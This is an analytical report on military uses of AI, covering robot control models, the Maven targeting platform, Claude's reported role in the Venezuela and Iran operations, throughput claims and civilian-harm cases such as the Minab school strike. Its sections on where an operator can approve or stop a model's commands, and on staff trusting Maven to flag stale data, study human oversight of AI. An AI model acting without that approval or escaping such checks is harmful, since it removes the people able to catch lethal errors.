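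Many newer models no longer use the number tokens, which are slow to generate and too coarse for fine, fast movements. Instead, a smaller network attached to the VLM generates a series of movements at once, and the robot carries them out while the model generates the next series. Google's Gemini Robotics (2025) controls a robot 50 times a second this way, with a large model in a data centre and a smaller part on the robot.

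Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, reported in 2025 that its model π0.5 could clean homes that were not in its training data. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's own tests of a later model of the same name. That model folded a T-shirt with a robot for which its training data included no laundry tasks, and did as well as expert human operators on their first attempts with that robot. It also loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer when a person coached it one step at a time.

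Other models handle navigation, such as NavFoM (2025), which steers four-legged robots, drones, wheeled robots and cars. Alibaba's Qwen-VLA (2026) combines navigation with handling objects. It scored 97.9 percent on LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks, and 59.6 percent on a test of following spoken-style directions through simulated buildings.

The LIBERO score is less impressive than it looks. In one variation of the benchmark that Kadam and Parsa review, two models that normally scored above 90 percent fell to zero when the testers moved the objects slightly, while π0.5 still scored 38 percent on one group of tasks. In another variation, a different camera angle or starting position cut success from about 95 percent to under 30, and many models largely ignored the instruction. A model can score very well by memorising where the cup stands, without using the instruction. A military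 robot would normally face moved cameras and unfamiliar sites.

A general language model can now control a robot without this kind of training, at least in simulation. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes a robotics contest entry that used a version of π0.5 for most tasks. The team gave 14 tasks to an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which had solved some tasks that the team's own model could not. Whether a model only writes text or also acts therefore depends a good deal on which software receives its output.

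### Approval between description and action

There seems to be no public evidence that any armed force has used RT-2 itself. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists 26 military systems with publicly documented AI or uncrewed capabilities, and RT-2 is not among them. The list gives only examples and relies on information up to 2024, so it can't rule out a secret or more recent project. RT-2's slow commands and dependence on a data centre would make it a strange choice for a weapon.

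Its successors have a milder form of the same problem. Kadam and Parsa found that every model whose developers named the hardware ran on a desktop or data-centre processor, and that small on-board chips appeared only in split systems. One of these runs a large model on a remote computer and a small one on the robot. It tolerates delays of up to six seconds, but jamming could easily last longer.

RT-2's design matters for the human role because one model can do the looking, the describing and the acting. A person then takes part only where the developers leave a place for it. Kadam and Parsa write the version with a readable middle step as a product of two probabilities, which in simplified form is

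P(movements, step | images, instruction) = P(step | images, instruction) × P(movements | images, step)

On a drone watching a wooded valley, for example, the first part of the model could turn video into a written instruction such as "follow the long vehicle", and the second part could turn that instruction into flight commands. Software can hold the instruction until an operator approves it or pass it straight on. Ai and colleagues designed π0.7 so that this text can come from a trained model or a person, and the part that moves the robot works the same way with either. An army could therefore add or remove an approval step in such a system without retraining any part of it.

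Removing the written step that an operator would approve saves time. If each approval takes ten seconds, a vehicle doing 50 kilometres an hour travels about 140 metres during each one. But a model that goes directly from images to movements produces no sentence to approve. At three commands a second, with eight numbers in each, it produces 240 numbers in ten seconds, too many for anyone to review as they arrive. The operator can approve the first instruction and press a stop button, but has little information in between for deciding whether to stop.

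The machine may not follow the step that an operator reads. If many models largely ignore their instructions when the scene changes, an operator might approve "follow the vehicle" and the machine might do something else. It is safer to put the control in ordinary software outside the model. RT-2's filter already limited which tokens the model could output, and a developer could use a similar one to exclude any command that releases a weapon. A person would then have to send that command through a separate channel.

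In an earlier paper, *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024), Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues go further and ask researchers to resist the use of large pretrained models in autonomous weapons. They argue that general models make it easier to build weapons that operate with no friendly soldiers nearby, while narrow models are easier to perfect and to fit into existing command systems. The trials of RT-2 give this some support, since pretraining helped most in unfamiliar situations. But a small detector wired to a steering system doesn't produce a sentence for an operator to read either. Keeping large models out of weapons would make some weapons less capable, but it would not by itself put a person in control.

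## Which armed forces use these models, and for what?

The best public evidence comes from the United States, whose forces used Anthropic's Claude in the 2026 war against Iran. Evidence about other countries is much more limited, and much of it concerns "AI" in general, which may mean an object detector rather than a foundation model.

American forces use language models mainly in two separate systems. The Maven Smart System handles intelligence and targets on classified networks. GenAI.mil is a website for unclassified work, such as asking ChatGPT to fill in a travel form, and is open to about 3 million military and civilian staff.

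### Maven's feeds, detectors and map

The Maven Smart System is one product of Project Maven, which also develops object detectors. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that every US combatant command now uses the Maven Smart System.

The bottom layer is data from sources that include drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents. US Central Command's version drew on 179 sources in 2024, according to Manson's reporting, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly. The number of sources shows how much work the integration software does, but it is a poor measure of the amount of data, because a live video feed and a table that changes once a week could each count as one source.

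Object detectors form the next layer. Project Maven's first detectors performed badly when the team took them to Somalia. They examined each frame of video separately, so the box around an object flickered. If a detector found a man in 80 percent of frames in a 30-frame-per-second video, his box would be missing from six frames every second. Analysts found this distracting and soon stopped using the software. The project then sent a specialist to work beside them and adjust the software. One question was whether to mark a person with an outlined box or a solid blob, since a blob could hide a weapon on his shoulder. Eventually a detector found someone hiding in bushes whom no analyst had noticed. Even so, Manson described the technology as "extremely shonky for years after that".

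None of this required a foundation model, and for a time the Pentagon managed the two kinds of software separately. From 2022, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency produced the vision models, while the Chief Digital and AI Office paid for the platform's licences and ran its text functions. In March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that office to take over the whole platform.

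Users can check the detectors' labels on a shared map, which Palantir's documentation describes as a live view that is the same for everyone connected to it. Cameron Stanley, who heads the Chief Digital and AI Office, said in September that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). According to ExecutiveGov, he also said that the Pentagon was finding uses for Maven in logistics, readiness and budgeting, and that the Iran war had shown the need for a better view of munitions stocks.

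The number of users is uncertain. Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 in May 2025. CSIS estimates that it now has roughly 80,000, a projection based on the claim by Palantir, the vendor, that the number doubles every six months.

### Matching weapons to targets

In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user selects a detected target, and Maven lists the aircraft and weapons that could strike it. The user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel, orders the strike and then watches its effects through the same interface.

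CSIS attributes the list to a recommendation algorithm, without saying what kind. An ordinary formula could do much of the ranking. Suppose an aircraft is 90 kilometres from the launcher and flies at 900 kilometres an hour, while an armed drone is 40 kilometres away and flies at 300. The aircraft arrives in 6 minutes and the drone in 8, so the aircraft ranks first on time. A similar calculation can remove any option without enough fuel. A language model would add little to this, though it could explain the result in words or let an officer type "leave out anything based at sea".

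*Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, lists other tasks that Maven's tools support, including estimates of civilian harm and assessments after a strike. It doesn't say which of them involve a language model.

### The language-model tools

Palantir connects Maven to language models through its Artificial Intelligence Platform. CSIS has seen unpublished Palantir documentation that lists three tools in the platform.

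Maven Threads lets users analyse documents that they upload. An analyst could load the 600 brickworks reports and ask for the night arrivals. Maven Agent Studio provides assistants that have access to an organisation's own information and software. Maven Logic lets staff build, test and release functions that run on a language model, without writing code. For example, someone could build a shared function that extracts fields from patrol notes. A badly worded prompt in that function would also affect the results of colleagues who use it.

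The same documentation describes machine-assisted disclosure, which helps staff share intelligence with allies. An officer normally has to check whether American rules allow a foreign partner to see a report. Maven tracks those rules, processes requests and automatically sends releasable intelligence to partner networks. Palantir says a language model powers Maven's policy library. That could mean the model only finds and explains the rules, while other software or a person decides whether to release a report.

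The table separates what each function is from how outsiders know about it.

| Function | Kind of software | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Combining feeds on one map | Data integration | Documentation and demonstrations |
| Marking objects in images | Object detector | Documentation and demonstrations |
| Ranking aircraft and weapons | Recommendation algorithm, type not stated | Pentagon demonstrations |
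| Threads, Agent Studio and Logic | Language model | Palantir documentation |
| Assisted disclosure | Language model and other software | Palantir documentation |
| Proposing courses of action | Language model | Palantir demonstrations and a named former official |
| Suggesting and ranking targets in Iran | Mixed or unclear | Newspaper reports |
| Identifying possible targets from Maven's data | Language model | Unnamed BBC sources |
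| Preparing one-page briefs | Language model | One unnamed BBC source |

Documentation is good evidence that a tool exists, but not of how many officers use it or how well it works. Demonstrations are weaker evidence. In 2023, Palantir showed an analyst asking an assistant about a battlefield, receiving proposed courses of action and carrying part of a plan forward, but CSIS notes that this illustrated planned functions. Sean Batir, the former technical chief, later told Manson that language models can help analysts interpret an enemy's intent and develop courses of action. His account is stronger evidence than the demonstration because he worked on the programme, though he left government in 2025.

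### Claude in Venezuela and Iran

The Pentagon began integrating Claude into Maven in late 2024, according to a Washington Post report summarised in Mail.ru's *WP*. Claude was then used to identify possible targets, track logistics and summarise intelligence from the field. American forces had used earlier versions of Maven during the withdrawal from Afghanistan in 2021 and to support Israel after the attacks of October 2023, so both uses began before Claude was added.

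In early 2026, American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, then president of Venezuela. The Washington Post reported that military planners used Claude to prepare the operation. CSIS says Claude ran through a Palantir system but does not name it, whereas Il Foglio's *Trump over dinner with Amodei* (2026) identifies it as Maven.

Il Foglio also reports that the operation appears in a federal appeals court order of 25 September. Administration officials had accused Anthropic of triggering Claude's safeguards, which they said put the operation and its personnel at risk. The accusation makes sense only if somebody was relying on Claude for part of the work. But it comes from one side in a legal dispute, and it does not establish whether Claude was summarising reports, drafting plans or doing something else.

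The evidence on Iran is better. On 17 March, about two and a half weeks into the war, Stanley said it would take more than a month to start moving away from the Anthropic products in use in operations there, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). He was responsible for Maven's text functions, so his statement is strong evidence that the military was using Claude, but it doesn't show what the military used it for.

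Central Command's commander and spokesperson said that the command was using a variety of AI tools, but did not name Maven. Manson separately reported that it was using Maven, with both computer vision and Claude.

The most detailed claims about targeting come from newspapers, and The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* collects the main ones. According to the Washington Post, Maven suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The Guardian reported that Maven also recommended weapons based on stocks and past performance against similar targets, and used automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike.

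These reports describe the output of the whole system, so they don't show that Claude chose hundreds of targets. The coordinates could have come from a sensor or a database, and the weapon recommendations from the kind of algorithm in the Pentagon's demonstrations. It is harder to tell what produced the legal check, because "automated reasoning" could mean fixed rules, such as comparing a location with the no-strike list, or a language model writing an assessment. The second would change a military lawyer's work much more.

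Later BBC reporting links the language models to targets more directly. *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC article reposted by MyJoyOnline, cites people familiar with the technology. They said analysts used Maven to organise satellite images and drone footage, and the data then went into Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying potential targets. Officials also often used the technology for one-page briefs that went up the chain of command. The source for the briefs had seen a demonstration by Palantir, which is weaker evidence than having watched officers prepare a brief during the war.

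A defence official also described to MIT Technology Review how chatbots could rank a list of targets. In a hypothetical case, an officer might paste in 20 suspected launcher sites, with the latest reports on each, and ask which to strike first given the commander's aims. The model could take account of remarks in the reports that don't fit any database field. But officers couldn't recalculate its ranking with a fixed formula, as they can a flight time, so they would have to read the reports to check it.

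Claude could also have had a role in weapons research. Manson reports that Anthropic entered a Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms but wasn't selected. OpenAI supported two bids. In such a system, a language model would turn a spoken order such as "move left" into instructions for the drones. This use would be closer to that of the robot models in the previous section, though turning speech into a command requires far less of a model than flying the drones.

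### The models in Maven now

The Pentagon no longer uses Claude in Maven, if its latest statement is accurate. On 5 October 2026, an official told the BBC that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had given the department six months to remove them on 27 February, after Anthropic refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The removal took more than seven months, and several people told the BBC that the military was still using Claude against Iran the week before the announcement.

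On 11 October, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said the Pentagon had replaced Anthropic's AI with models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). He said that users who build AI applications choose the models themselves.

His list covers the whole department, so it doesn't show which model answers a question typed into Maven. Il Foglio wrote in September that the Pentagon had replaced Anthropic with OpenAI, and two of the BBC's sources said that OpenAI's tools had become more common in some military departments. Scientific American reports that OpenAI signed an agreement for classified networks within hours of the Pentagon blacklisting Anthropic. OpenAI is therefore the most likely main replacement, but several models may well be running side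 by side. That would be fairly natural with Maven Logic, where one model could translate documents, for example, and another could fill in database fields.

Sankar said that the change had no operational impact. Belfiore (2026) points out in *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* that Sankar was speaking as a contractor to the American military. Palantir also advertises that its software works with many models, so it has a commercial reason to describe the switch as easy. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, drew nearly the opposite lesson from the delay, telling the BBC that these models are "not just plug and play" and can be painful to remove.

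Both could be right about different parts of the job. Once a new model is running on a classified network, choosing it from a menu may take seconds. But staff will have built prompts and functions around how Claude usually responds. If a function is meant to return three fields from a patrol note and the new model adds a sentence of explanation, the next program may reject the result. A subtler change, such as recording a "possible launcher" as a "launcher", would produce no error message. Staff need to repeat their tests with the new model, and the delay suggests that either the testing or the network approvals took a long time.

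An army can keep a copy of an open-weight model on its own servers, so the developer can't withdraw or change it after a disagreement. The army must then maintain the model itself.

### GenAI.mil and office work

The Pentagon's AI portal, GenAI.mil, opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced on 9 February that ChatGPT would join it, but the site did not add ChatGPT until 31 August, when it also added xAI's Grok. Claude is missing because of the contract dispute, although DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* notes that the Pentagon originally planned to include it.

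All three models on GenAI.mil are approved for Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified information. A user can upload a draft contract but not a classified target folder, so the site's existence is not evidence that Grok or Gemini helps to choose targets.

Most of the known uses are ordinary office tasks. Lopez's official Pentagon article, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, mentions planning, policy, logistics and administration. ChatGPT users can make custom assistants for repeated jobs such as travel forms and replies to contracting opportunities, and Grok offers reusable "playbooks" for similar purposes. Stanley said the Pentagon was also testing AI for routine contract language, where about 90 percent of the terms are standard.

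Lopez suggests that three models give staff a first, second and third opinion. Comparing the answers could reveal a mistake made by only one model. But if all three use the same outdated regulation, they may give the same wrong answer, so the user still has to check the source.

Use of the site has grown quickly. Emil Michael, the under-secretary, said around June 2026 that it had gone from 80,000 users to 1.5 million, according to The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*. By the end of August, the total was 1.7 million, or about 57 percent of a workforce of 3 million, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (2026). Hegseth had told every member of the department to log in and make AI part of their daily work, so the total may reflect compliance with that instruction as much as the site's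 usefulness. It also doesn't distinguish people who logged in once from those who use the site every day.

Older software also still does some administrative work. RUSI cites more than 200 AI use cases and 55 models, at different stages of deployment, at the Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies American forces. One common use of AI in logistics, forecasting when a part will wear out, doesn't need a language model.

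### Israel's model of intercepted Arabic

In March 2025, the Guardian and +972 Magazine reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, had built a language model from intercepted Arabic phone calls and messages. The model was still in training in the second half of 2024. The reports confirm that the unit was developing a foundation model, but not that it had put the model into service.

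Written Arabic on the web is often formal, while people on the phone use local dialects, abbreviations and names that only their friends would recognise. A model trained on intercepts learns to predict that kind of language. It could then help an analyst search calls by meaning, summarise a conversation or work out whom a nickname refers to. However, fluency in a dialect isn't enough to determine whether a speaker is joking or repeating a rumour.

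Israel's better-known Lavender system, which rated people as suspected militants, is separate software, so reports about it are not evidence that this language model selects targets. The joint American and Israeli campaign against Iran also does not show that Israeli forces used Claude.

### China's adapted models

Chinese researchers have adapted foundation models for military use. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers, some of them at the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had built ChatBIT from Meta's open-weight Llama model. They trained it further on about 100,000 records of military dialogue so that it could answer questions on military subjects. This was far less text than Llama was pretrained on, so most of ChatBIT's general ability must have come from Meta's model.

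The researchers did not say whether any unit had put ChatBIT into service. In October 2025, Reuters described military procurement notices and research that named models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. A procurement notice is better evidence of demand than a research paper because a military body is offering to pay for something, but it doesn't show that the product arrived or worked.

RUSI lists China, Russia, Ukraine and the UK among the countries where AI has become integral to modernising targeting. It doesn't name a foundation model used by any of the four, so the AI it refers to could be object detectors alone.

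### NATO's purchase and American support for Ukraine

NATO acquired its own version of Maven in March 2025. Its announcement confirmed that the system includes language models but didn't name any. Claude's use in the American version is weak evidence that NATO uses it too, because NATO runs a separate system with its own networks and approvals. More recently, *AI #195*, an issue of Zvi's newsletter, listed a partnership between OpenAI and NATO, which may or may not involve Maven.

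The clearest example in Ukraine is the US using Maven to support Ukrainian forces. According to Manson, Maven drew on TikTok posts with location tags and could alert users when a member of the public posted about a missile explosion. The US also analysed the mood of local posts to judge whether people were losing the will to fight or turning towards Russia. This helped show where American support and Ukraine's limited troops and ammunition would do the most good.

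Older text classifiers can also sort posts by mood. Some of this work probably took place before Claude was added to Maven, and Manson doesn't attribute it to a large language model. It is therefore an assumption that a foundation model was used for this task.

When a report mentions an "AI drone" in Ukraine, the drone is also more likely to use a small detector than a foundation model, unless the developer names a larger model. Manson puts Ukraine's drone production at four million in a single year, and jamming gives both sides a reason to build drones that can finish an attack without a radio link. A small detector can do this on a cheap on-board chip by keeping a vehicle in the centre of the picture.

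## How much faster has targeting become, and has accuracy kept pace?

Maven has almost certainly made parts of the targeting cycle much faster. How much faster is uncertain, because the best-known figures measure different things and mostly come from people involved in the work. No comparable figures exist for accuracy. The only evidence is one study of strikes in Somalia and a few investigations of single strikes.

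### From 100 targets a day to 5,000

The most common claim is that American forces could process fewer than 100 targets a day with older methods, 1,000 with computer vision and 5,000 with language models. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) attributes the last two numbers to Manson. CSIS reports that her book also quotes an unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, who said that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and that language models had added a further fivefold gain. Dividing 1,000 by ten gives a starting figure of about 100, so these multiples closely match the daily totals. The two sets of figures may be the same claim, in which case they don't confirm each other.

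The numbers are estimates of how many targets the system "could process", not counts of targets struck. It's also unclear whether processing means marking an object in an image, adding it to a list, or completing a folder with a weapon and an estimate of civilian harm. At 5,000 targets a day, the system would process one about every 17 seconds. Software can easily mark objects at that rate, but doing all the work described earlier for the missile launcher would require an enormous staff.

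Language models may not account for all of the fivefold gain either. Claude was added to Maven in late 2024, and the number of data sources and users grew over the same period, so a comparison of Maven before and after Claude would also include the effects of that growth.

### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps tested Maven in an exercise series called Scarlet Dragon. According to an assessment quoted by CSIS, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people in 2023 and 2024 matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 people that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If the two cells did the same work, output per person rose about a hundredfold.

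But one cell was in an exercise and the other in a war, and an exercise can leave out much of what keeps a wartime staff busy, such as broken communications, allied requests and an enemy trying to hide. The quoted passage doesn't define "performance", and other technology had improved in the two decades between the two cells. The count of 20 may also exclude people whose work the cell depends on, such as drone crews, distant analysts and the contractors who maintain the software. Claude can't have caused the result, because the exercises took place before or around the time the Pentagon began adding it. If the gain is real, it came mostly from data integration and object detectors.

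In *Measuring the Machines that Kill*, benvanroo writes that a senior targeting officer could handle 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. He worked on Project Maven's software from 2018 to 2020 and now runs a defence AI company, but he takes this figure from public sources, including Wikipedia. He also mentions a goal of 1,000 decisions an hour.

Going from 30 to 80 is a 2.7-fold increase, far less than a hundredfold. Both figures could be right, because software can replace most of the people who copied data between systems, while the officer who has to look at each target speeds up much less.

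### A thousand targets struck in a day

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war against Iran, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. This figure counts strikes, unlike the others. CSIS calls it a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven but does not give the earlier number or its source.

Manson is more cautious. She told Hendrix that the pace "doesn't have to be because of AI", although Central Command says that AI has cut some processes from days or hours to as little as seconds. A first-day total depends heavily on how many aircraft and missiles are in position, and also on how much planning staff did beforehand, since most opening-day targets are deliberate. At least one site struck that day had been listed in American databases as a military facility for years.

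*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, reports that the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault in the last days of February, which shortened the time for finalising targets. People involved in the Pentagon's internal review said that preparing lists of proposed targets took several minutes in Maven, compared with hours in past conflicts. The software therefore helped staff meet a deadline that resulted from the administration's demand.

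The pace of strikes after the first day suggests that processing was not the main limit. By early April, Central Command had announced strikes on about 12,000 targets, according to Manson. That is an average of about 300 a day over roughly six weeks. A system that could process 5,000 targets a day could have handled all 12,000 in two and a half days. Either the supply of weapons, aircraft and worthwhile targets limited the pace, or "processing" a target covers only a small part of the work needed to strike it.

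### Machine plans against human plans

A controlled comparison gives people and machines the same problem and measures the time they take and the quality of their answers. *COA-GPT* (2024), by Goecks and Waytowich of the US Army Research Laboratory, was an early experiment with language models in military planning. The researchers gave GPT-4 models a mission, military doctrine and a terrain description, and the models returned courses of action within seconds. The researchers then simulated the plans in a version of the computer game StarCraft II modified to resemble a ground battle.

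The plans generally scored better than those of reinforcement-learning programs, which learn by playing the game many times, but they led to more friendly casualties. Because the experiment compared GPT-4 with other programs, it provides little evidence about whether GPT-4 planned better than a trained staff. The models are old now, so their casualty figures are a poor guide to those of current models.

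The US Air Force has since compared machines with people directly in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Companies and military programmers built tools for battle managers, who assign aircraft and weapons to tasks during a fight. The battle managers worked on simulated problems with and without the tools. After the second experiment, in 2025, the Air Force said that machines had produced recommendations in under ten seconds and offered 30 times as many options as people working alone. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

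The Air Force also said that 97 percent of the best machine's solutions were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 percent of the human solutions, which took about 19 minutes. This is the strongest public evidence that speed need not reduce accuracy, but it has weaknesses. Comparing the best machine with people in general is unfair, because picking the winner afterwards favours whichever tool happened to do well. The Air Force announced the results in press releases rather than a full study, so outsiders can't check how the judges defined "viable". A general on the programme also warned in 2025 that not all of the machines' options were viable. The announcements describe the tools only in general terms, so the results can't be attributed to language models.

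DASH also tested a part of the work that suits machines. The target had already been identified and the available aircraft listed. At Minab, as described below, the error was in the description of the target. A tool that produces 300 excellent ways to strike a target does not prevent a strike on a school that has been wrongly described as one.

### Why a tenfold tool does not give a tenfold gain

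Suppose preparing one target takes an hour. The staff spend 48 minutes gathering and arranging data and 12 minutes thinking about what the data mean and whether to recommend a strike. New software does the data work ten times faster, cutting it to 4.8 minutes. The thinking still takes 12 minutes, so the whole job takes 16.8 minutes, about 3.6 times faster than before.

The same reasoning works for any job. Let T be the original time, p the share of it that the software speeds up, and s the number of times faster that share becomes. The untouched part still takes (1 − p)T, and the faster part takes pT/s. The overall gain, S, is the old time divided by the new:

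S = T / ((1 − p)T + pT/s) = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. In the example, p is 48/60 = 0.8. The table shows what happens as the software improves.

| Speed-up of the data work | Total time per target | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 36 minutes | 1.7 times |
| 10 times | 16.8 minutes | 3.6 times |
| 100 times | 12.5 minutes | 4.8 times |
| Instant | 12 minutes | 5 times |

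However fast the software gets, the speedup can't exceed 1/(1 − p), which here is a factor of five. The staff can get past that limit only by also shortening the 12 minutes of deliberation.

By this formula, the publicly claimed fiftyfold gain, from 100 targets a day to 5,000, is possible with the same staff only if human deliberation took up no more than 2 percent of the original work. If analysts spent 3 percent of their time on analysis, as Cukor recalls, the gain could be at most 33-fold. To reach fiftyfold, the force would need more people, less deliberation per target or a looser definition of a processed target. benvanroo also cites a fall in targeting timelines from twelve hours to under a minute, a gain of more than 720-fold. That leaves less than a minute for any human work not done in advance.

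A force can also raise its daily total by having several people work in parallel, which the formula leaves out. Faster preparation makes the human step easier to overload. In the example, the software can deliver 12.5 prepared targets an hour, but one officer who needs 12 minutes for each can handle only five. After an eight-hour shift, 60 targets are waiting. The commander can assign two or three officers to the job, leave most of the targets alone, or let the officer spend under five minutes on each. The last choice requires no extra officers that day and produces the highest throughput per officer.

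### What the strikes in Somalia show

Throughput is easy to measure because software logs each target. Measuring accuracy requires someone to find out afterwards who was in the building or car, often in a place that American investigators can't or don't visit. benvanroo estimates that a language model might improve the accuracy of individual targeting decisions by 5 to 8 percent, but he says the figure is illustrative and that no direct tests of Claude on such work exist.

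The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison comes from Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, and concerns Maven's early object detectors, not language models. The detectors reached Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017, according to Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026), which takes the date from Manson's reporting. Airwars compared the two years before their arrival with the two years after. The first, second and fourth rows of the table are Airwars figures published by The Intercept and repeated in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). The third row is calculated by division.

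| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike, minimum | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Deaths rose to 3.2 times the earlier number, mostly because there were 2.4 times as many strikes. Deaths per strike rose by about a third, which matters more for accuracy, but the evidence for that increase is weak. The share of strikes that caused harm rose from one in seven (about nine of 64) to one in five (about 31 of 153). If the underlying rate of harm had stayed the same, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in four.

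The rules also changed shortly before Maven arrived, when President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which relaxed an earlier requirement of near certainty. That could explain both the additional strikes and the greater harm per strike. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so some of the 153 may not have involved Maven. Analysts in Somalia also stopped using the first detectors for a time, which makes it even less likely that the software influenced every strike.

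The study therefore doesn't show that Maven caused more civilian deaths. It is better evidence against the claim that the detectors greatly reduced harm, since deaths per strike should then have fallen, unless the looser rules cancelled out the benefit. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That seems a fair reading of the numbers, but they don't support the headline's suggestion that Maven caused the rise in deaths.

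### A correct detection at Barisha

In another early case, a detector worked properly and still contributed to a strike on the wrong people. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance was aimed at the compound. About 300 metres away, a man named Barakat was travelling home with two friends after a day's work at an olive press.

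According to Shabibi, Maven's computer vision detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters hit Barakat's vehicle. Both of his friends died, and he lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand. The American military rejected his claim that it had harmed civilians. It opened a second review after an investigation by the broadcaster NPR, but never released the results.

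The detector helped with the find step of the targeting cycle by correctly detecting a vehicle, and an engineer scoring it on that night's video would have counted a success. If the three men were farm workers, as Barakat says, the mistake came afterwards, in the fix step, when somebody concluded that the vehicle was a threat.

Without the detector, the vehicle might have driven past unnoticed. When a detector finds more objects, people have to decide what more of them are, and during a raid they have little time to do so. Barisha is better evidence about a detector's influence than the Somalia totals because the detection and the strike came so close together, but it is one case and the military disputes part of it.

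### The school at Minab

The most serious known error of the Iran war happened on its first day, when two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Bloomberg's investigation found that more than 150 people died, including at least 123 children. ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026) lists 156 dead, with a slightly different breakdown of 120 pupils, 26 staff, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic.

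The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided it from the base by 2017. By 2018 the school had brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. According to the Los Angeles Times, an American analyst noticed changes to the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database used for targeting. That database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

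According to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, The New York Times found that targeting officials had used satellite images that were about seven years old and did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the commercial images, since a picture from 2019 should have shown the walls and the pitch. The targeting images may have been older than seven years or not detailed enough, or the officials may have looked at them without recognising a school. The Pentagon's full report should make it possible to tell which explanation is correct.

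The old entry went into Maven with other possible targets, and the site was among the recommended targets for the first day. Officials who worked on the internal investigation told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though the officials didn't know why. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

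Both accounts could be true. The software may have done what the contract required while its users believed it did more. Maven's main selling point is that it brings scattered sources together, so an officer might reasonably have assumed that a note about a changed building would appear. But the note was in a disconnected system, so Maven could not have shown it.

There were also fewer people to notice the error. Defense Secretary Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90 percent, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews were not mandatory but had become routine in recent years, and one would have included mapping the civilians and civilian buildings around the target. The officials could not say whether a review would have raised doubts about the site. Still, the school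 operated openly, and someone assigned to look for civilians would have had a better chance of finding it than someone with minutes to complete a list.

### The official findings so far

Reuters reported on 5 March that an initial military inquiry had found American forces probably responsible for the school strike. By July, Democratic senators were demanding the full investigation's results (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff the report would stay unpublished until after the midterm elections on 3 November, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). By 27 November, the Pentagon had still not released the report, and the United States had not formally accepted responsibility. In May, however, Central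 Command's chief, Admiral Brad Cooper, had linked the impact to an American attack when he spoke to the House of Representatives.

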